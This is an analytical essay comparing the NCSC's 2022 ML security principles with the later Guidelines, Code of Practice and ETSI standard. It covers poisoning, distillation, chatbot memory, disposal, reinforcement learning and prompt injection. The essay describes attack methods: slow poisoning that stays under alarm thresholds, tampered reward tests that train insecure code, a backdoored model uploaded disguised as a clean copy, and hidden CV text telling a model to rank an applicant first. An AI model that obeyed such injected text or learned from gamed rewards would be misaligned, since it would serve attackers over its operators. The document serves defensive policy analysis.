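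Limiting what the model reveals seems to have done more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This applies principle 3.3 to a language model. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company can count only the copying it detects.

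OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted withheld reasoning by manipulating their interactions with its models, without breaking into a database or defeating encryption. Defences against this kind of extraction can also affect honest users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers raise false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that the company may block a legitimate request and still charge for it. At that rate, a million legitimate requests could produce up to 1,000 false alarms.

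### Models that learn in use

In principle 4.1, the NCSC defines *continual learning* as any case in which data collected during operation affect the model's behaviour. Its example is adding one data point to a *k-nearest-neighbour* model, which stores labelled examples and gives each new case the most common label among the k examples most similar to it. This kind of model has no separate training stage, so a new example can change its behaviour at once.

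Suppose a bank uses such a model with k = 3 to detect fraud, and adds every undisputed payment to the store as "legitimate". A fraudster could make two harmless payments that closely resemble a fraudulent one he is planning. If both are among the fraudulent payment's three nearest neighbours, they outvote the third and the model approves the fraud. The broad definition is useful because it counts additions to the store as learning. Without it, the bank's engineers might assume that the model does not learn in use, since nobody has retrained it, and fail to check the store.

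A model that learns in use is harder to attack, because an attacker who spends a month perfecting an attack on a copy may find that the original has changed. Learning in use also helps with *drift*, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model's training out of date. But it lets outsiders influence the model. The NCSC's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages.

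A retrained model can also lose abilities it had before, which specialists call *forgetting*. If a bank retrains its model on six months of payments that include no cheque fraud, the new version may no longer recognise that kind of fraud. An attacker might cause this by supplying data that crowd out the old cases.

In principle 4.2, the NCSC tells owners to treat a retrained model as a new one. Owners should filter incoming data, for example by checking for hateful words, and have people review what the filters remove. The updated model should meet set performance targets before it replaces the old one. Owners can run it alongside the old version in an isolated environment, or release it to a small group of users first. They should also be able to return to an earlier version. An update that stays on one user's device may need less testing because it affects only that copy, though copies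 on different devices will then start to behave differently.

Automated checks make it practical to test each update to a system that retrains several times a day, but they can miss backdoors and slow poisoning. If an alarm goes off when the detection rate falls by one percentage point between versions, an attacker who lowers the rate by half a point a week can cut it by ten points in 20 weeks without triggering the alarm. The NCSC suggests comparing each update with the original or the previous version. Owners should do both, although comparing with the original will also raise alarms about legitimate changes. After an attack, owners have to restore the old model and remove the poisoned data, or the next round of training will bring the problem back.

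#### Chatbots with memory

Many chatbots now store notes about their users, for example that someone is a nurse or prefers short answers, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. This does not change the model's weights, so whether it counts as continual learning depends on how literally one takes the definition.

Taken literally, the definition covers a chatbot's notes, since they are data collected during operation that affect how the model behaves. The nearest-neighbour example also shows that learning does not require retraining. One could object that the stored examples are part of a nearest-neighbour model, while a chatbot's notes are another input to an unchanged model. If the notes count, the earlier messages in a single conversation seem to count too, and the definition would then cover nearly every chatbot.

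The notes' persistence matters for security because a false note can affect conversations weeks later, when the user no longer remembers where it came from. Most of the NCSC's precautions make sense here. The developer can filter what the system saves, record the source of each note, and let users inspect and delete notes. Keeping each user's notes separate limits the damage, much as keeping a model's learning on one device does. If notes from many users go into a shared store, one malicious user can affect everyone, as with Tay. Forgetting in the NCSC's sense is not a concern while the weights stay fixed. Nobody could retest the whole system after every new note, but the developer can test in advance how the chatbot behaves when its memory contains hostile or false notes.

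### Disposal and lessons

Under Principle 5.1, a trained model counts as a representation of its training data. Someone who finds a discarded copy can run membership inference or inversion attacks on it indefinitely, with no throttling or logs. If an organisation deletes its patient records but leaves the model on an old laptop, some of the records may still be recoverable. The NCSC therefore recommends disposing of the model in a way that suits the sensitivity of the data. This is hardest for models on devices outside the organisation's control, such as the doorbell cameras, so the NCSC wants teams to plan for the end of the model's life when they set its requirements.

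How much a model reveals about its training data depends on its type. A nearest-neighbour model contains its training examples. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a less common type, kernel logistic regression, which uses some of the training examples in its calculations, and recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from its outputs. The lender's model consists of three numbers, and if it was trained on thousands of customers, an attacker could learn almost nothing about any one of them from those numbers. Treating every model as carefully as its training data is a sensible default, but an organisation can relax this rule for models it understands well.

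If an organisation destroys everything, it may be unable to defend decisions that it based on the model. The NCSC tells owners to consider how long they might have to defend such decisions, and whether they would need the logs, the weights or the training data to do so. If a customer challenges a refused loan three years later, the lender can check the logs to see what information it used and what the model returned. With the weights, it can run the case again and see whether a different income would have changed the result. It may need the training data to investigate whether the model was biased. If the model learns in use, the lender needs the version from the day of the decision, so it has to archive versions throughout the model's life. Each archived copy needs the same protection as the original.

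Under principle 5.2, the team reviews its security decisions and any incidents, records the lessons, and shares them at conferences or in journals and blogs. Before sharing them, it applies the test from principle 1.3 to decide which details would help attackers. The NCSC also recommends a process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities and another for sharing information about threats. Both processes are useful long before a model is retired, since a flaw found in its first year may also affect other companies' products. The NCSC moved both processes to the operation stage in 2024.

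## What the later guidelines, revision and code of practice kept, changed and dropped

The NCSC's 2024 revision was one of several documents that grew out of the 2022 principles. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, gave the first sign of this further work in a 2023 speech at the London think tank Chatham House (*Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, 2023). She compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, whose enthusiasts gave little thought to security because they expected people to behave responsibly. She said the NCSC had already produced principles for ML and would "go much further", and that AI vendors should build in security from the start.

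That November, 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed the NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the Guidelines). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the 17 organisations that contributed. The Guidelines refer readers to the 2022 principles for advice on choosing a model, and list them first under further reading. When the NCSC rewrote the principles in May 2024, it said the new version would help "underpin" the Guidelines.

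The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a UK ministry, based a code of practice on the Guidelines. In May 2024, DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* opened a consultation on a draft. The final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (the Code), appeared in January 2025. Eight of the draft's 12 principles had titles copied word for word from headings in the Guidelines. Two of these, "secure your supply chain" and "secure your infrastructure", had been themes of the 2022 principles.

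| Document | Issued by | Items | Stages | Main readers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 principles | NCSC | 16 principles | 5 | Anyone who develops, deploys or operates ML | Advice |
| Guidelines, November 2023 | NCSC, CISA and 21 partner agencies | 17 guidelines | 4 | Providers of AI systems | Advice |
| 2024 revision, May 2024 | NCSC | 15 principles | 5 | As in 2022 | Advice |
| Code, January 2025 | UK government | 13 principles with 72 provisions | 5 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Voluntary |

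The NCSC kept most of its 2022 advice in the revision. It merged six principles into three and created separate principles for cleaning the inputs to a model in use and for handling incidents and reported vulnerabilities. The NCSC notes, for example, that cleaning an image by compressing it as a JPEG can sometimes remove the tiny changes that make an evasion attack work. Compression helps least against attackers who know about it, since they can look for changes that survive it.

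### A retrained model as a new model

All four documents give much the same advice about updating a model. In 2022 the NCSC told owners to treat a retrained model as a new one, and it repeated this in 2024. The NCSC and CISA tell providers that changes to "data, models or prompts" can alter a system's behaviour, and ask them to treat "major updates like new versions". Under provision 11.2 of the Code, developers should treat major updates as new versions and repeat the security testing.

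The later wording covers more kinds of change, including changes to a chatbot's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Rewriting these instructions may make the chatbot behave quite differently without any retraining.

But the word "major" also excludes some changes, and none of the documents defines it. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every night. The 2022 rule would treat the model as new each morning, but under the Code perhaps none of the year's 365 updates is major, even if together they transform the model. An attacker who poisons the data slowly would benefit from this. Provision 12.4 partly addresses the problem by recommending that developers and operators watch for gradual changes in behaviour.

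### Responsibility for security

The 2022 principles were for everyone involved with a system. In their later guidelines, NCSC and CISA put most of the responsibility on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. They argue that users, including companies that build someone else's model into their own product, usually can't see enough of the model or lack the expertise to judge its risks. They therefore say providers should reduce the risks themselves where they can, and otherwise tell users which risks remain and how to use the system securely.

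Evidence from buyers supports this. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) reports telephone interviews with 350 British businesses that used AI or planned to. For every type of AI, businesses most commonly adopted it by buying external software or a ready-made system. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their models and systems, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Customers like these are unlikely to push a supplier to improve its security.

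Providers should also make the most secure setting the default, or ideally the only option, and ask users to opt in to riskier capabilities. They should supply audit logs at no extra charge so customers can investigate incidents. In 2022, the NCSC had recommended a formal security review before release. The NCSC and CISA went further, telling providers to release a system only after evaluating its security, for example by red teaming, and to be clear with users about its known limitations.

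The Code divides the work between named groups. If a hospital buys a system that sorts patients by urgency, the company that trained the model is the *developer*, and the hospital, which runs it, is the *system operator*. Whoever controls the data is a *data custodian*, and there may be several. The nurses who use the system are *end-users*. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the operator, who has to tell the end-users.

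The provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and 49 of the 72 contain a "shall". For example, developers must test every system they release and operators must log what the system and its users do, but independent testing and log analysis are only recommended. Provision 11.2, on major updates, is also a recommendation.

A buyer can ask a supplier which of these requirements it meets, which was not possible with the 2022 principles. Some are hard to meet. Provision 2.2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but nobody can guarantee this when, by the NCSC's own account, many defences are immature. Provision 3.4 itself states that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. A reasonable reading of 2.2 is that the system should limit the damage when an attack succeeds,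 as the NCSC recommended in 2022.

The division of responsibilities also leaves a gap. The Code probably doesn't cover businesses that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, and it doesn't seem to cover public websites where anyone can share models. The NCSC describes how researchers tampered with a language model and uploaded it to such a site, disguised as a clean copy of a popular one. Under the Code, the organisation that downloads the model has to catch the tampering by re-running evaluations, which can miss a backdoor.

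### Advice that dropped out

Withholding information from attackers was a separate principle in 2022. It has no heading in the Guidelines or the Code, but parts of it survive in both. In the Guidelines, NCSC and CISA advise providers not to reveal unnecessary detail in a system's outputs. Under the Code, developers should check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the private parts of a model. Neither document includes the 2022 advice to think before announcing which open model a product is based on. The NCSC kept that advice in 2024 and extended it to services built on open language models.

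The Code can even work against it. An operator that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing and share the document with end-users. For a public chatbot, those end-users include any attacker who opens an account, and the document may well name the model. The operator could describe the risks without naming the model, but the justification would then be harder for users to check.

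The advice to match a model's complexity to its data has nearly disappeared too. The NCSC and CISA guidelines list complexity as one consideration among several and refer readers to the 2022 principles for more. The Code has no provision on model size. Its closest provision, 3.1.2, requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system does not need, such as a model's ability to process images in a text-only product.

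The 2022 principles included the end of a model's life as a stage, which the Guidelines dropped and the final Code restored. The Guidelines have four stages, from design to operation, and mention decommissioning only in passing, under *technical debt*, the future work created by engineering shortcuts. The draft of the Code had no end-of-life principle either. *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) gives DSIT's reasons for adding one. One reason was that some respondents had asked for it, though fewer than 15% of those who answered the question. DSIT also cited a wish to align with other international work and a Council of Europe declaration, supported by the UK, that refers to a definition of the AI lifecycle that can include end of life. DSIT did not mention the 2022 principles.

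The Code's principle on retiring models is narrower than the 2022 one. It requires organisations to involve data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" when they retire a model. Unlike the 2022 principles, it does not discuss how long an organisation might need the model to defend past decisions, so a lender could delete everything immediately and still comply. The Code also has no counterpart to the 2022 advice to share lessons with other organisations, although it requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

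### Reinforcement learning

The NCSC's 2022 principles left out *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The international Guidelines cover it, because "all types of ML are in scope". Six months later, the NCSC excluded it again from the revision, which was meant to support the Guidelines with more detailed advice. The NCSC wrote that the principles might provide a foundation for reinforcement learning work, but that developers would probably need additional security measures.

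The exclusion matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers train the leading language models partly by reinforcement learning. After a model has learned from a large body of text, people compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards for the first. Developers also reward models for solving programming and mathematics problems whose answers software can check.

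This creates new targets for an attacker. Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of automated tests. Someone who tampers with the tests can reward the model for writing insecure code. The model writes the programs itself during training, so there is no mislabelled dataset for an auditor to find. As well as keeping versions of the training data, as the NCSC recommends, the team would have to protect and record the tests, the reward model and the human ratings.

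The two broader documents, the NCSC and CISA guidelines and the Code, include human feedback among the sources of training data that developers should document. The guidelines also name corrupted user feedback as a form of poisoning. A language model developer can use the NCSC's detailed advice for the first part of training, but has only general guidance for reinforcement learning.

### Prompt injection

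*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in material that the model will read. For example, an applicant could add white text on a white background to his CV, telling a recruitment system to rank him first. The 2022 principles do not mention the attack, which the programmer Simon Willison named that September, a few weeks after they came out.

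The NCSC and CISA named prompt injection in 2023 as one way to make a system misbehave. In 2024 the NCSC classed it as a kind of evasion attack. It recommended filtering what users can enter and limiting the model's access to sensitive data, but warned that these measures cannot rule out an attack. The introduction to the Code gives indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own code, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it by name. The most relevant is provision 2.6, that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

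In December 2025 the NCSC compared the attack with an older one in a blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can end the intended command and start another, such as one that lists every customer. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

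Language models have no such separation. The operator's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as one stream of text, and the model predicts what should come next. It may usually follow the right instructions, but nothing in its design guarantees this. The NCSC concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should concentrate on limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model. For instance, an email assistant that has read mail from a stranger could ask the user to confirm every message before sending it. This applies the 2022 advice on planning for failure to an attack the NCSC had not considered at the time.

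### From consultation to standard

DSIT received 123 responses to its consultation. Of the 116 that answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard and 11% opposed it, some because they wanted mandatory requirements immediately. Support for including each of the 12 draft principles ranged from 83%, for securing the supply chain, to 90%, for raising staff awareness. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not represent industry as a whole.

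Opinion was more divided on whether the draft had enough detail. Of 107 responses, 45% said it did, 32% said it did not, and 23% did not know. DSIT wrongly called the 45% "a majority" but commissioned more guidance. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos works through the provisions for four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a large commercial language model and an open-access one. He lists the NCSC's principles and the Guidelines among his references. He does not explain how to verify that an organisation complies, leaving that to standards bodies and the assurance industry.

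The government took the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which lets industry take part and publishes its standards for free. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same number of principles and provisions as the Code. ETSI also published TR 104 128, a guide to applying the specification. In December it released a revised version of the specification as a European Standard, EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on both the Guidelines and the Code. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved it, which a technical specification does not need.

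None of these documents is binding on its own. A European standard can gain legal weight if an EU law relies on it, because a product that meets the standard may then count as complying with that law. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223 in its catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). In July 2026 DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) still described the Code as voluntary and announced an update to match the standard. A customer can bind a supplier to the provisions by contract, and the Code recommends that organisations ensure their external providers follow it.

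### Uptake

Between November 2025 and January 2026, DSIT surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services and found that 92% knew of the Code and 86% knew of the ETSI standard. Half said they referred to the Code when creating or selling services. Companies that knew of these documents rated how much the documents were likely to influence their work at 6.1 out of 10 on average, and some said the Code mainly confirmed what they already did. Because the surveyed companies sell AI security services, they are probably much more aware of these documents than businesses that use AI.

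Among those businesses, security measures specific to AI are much less common. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 47% of the 239 businesses already using AI had none, and 13% were unsure. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of these, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices to manage its security risks. The difference between the surveys is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier one included a larger share of medium and large firms and the later figure includes businesses that were only considering AI.

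In the 2025/2026 survey, 1% of businesses said they had looked to the NCSC for information on cyber security, while 27% mentioned outside consultants or IT providers. Most businesses that learn of the Code's requirements may therefore do so through the companies that sell them security services. When DSIT asked AI security companies what would encourage them to expand those services, 70% chose more demand from clients and 51% chose legislation.
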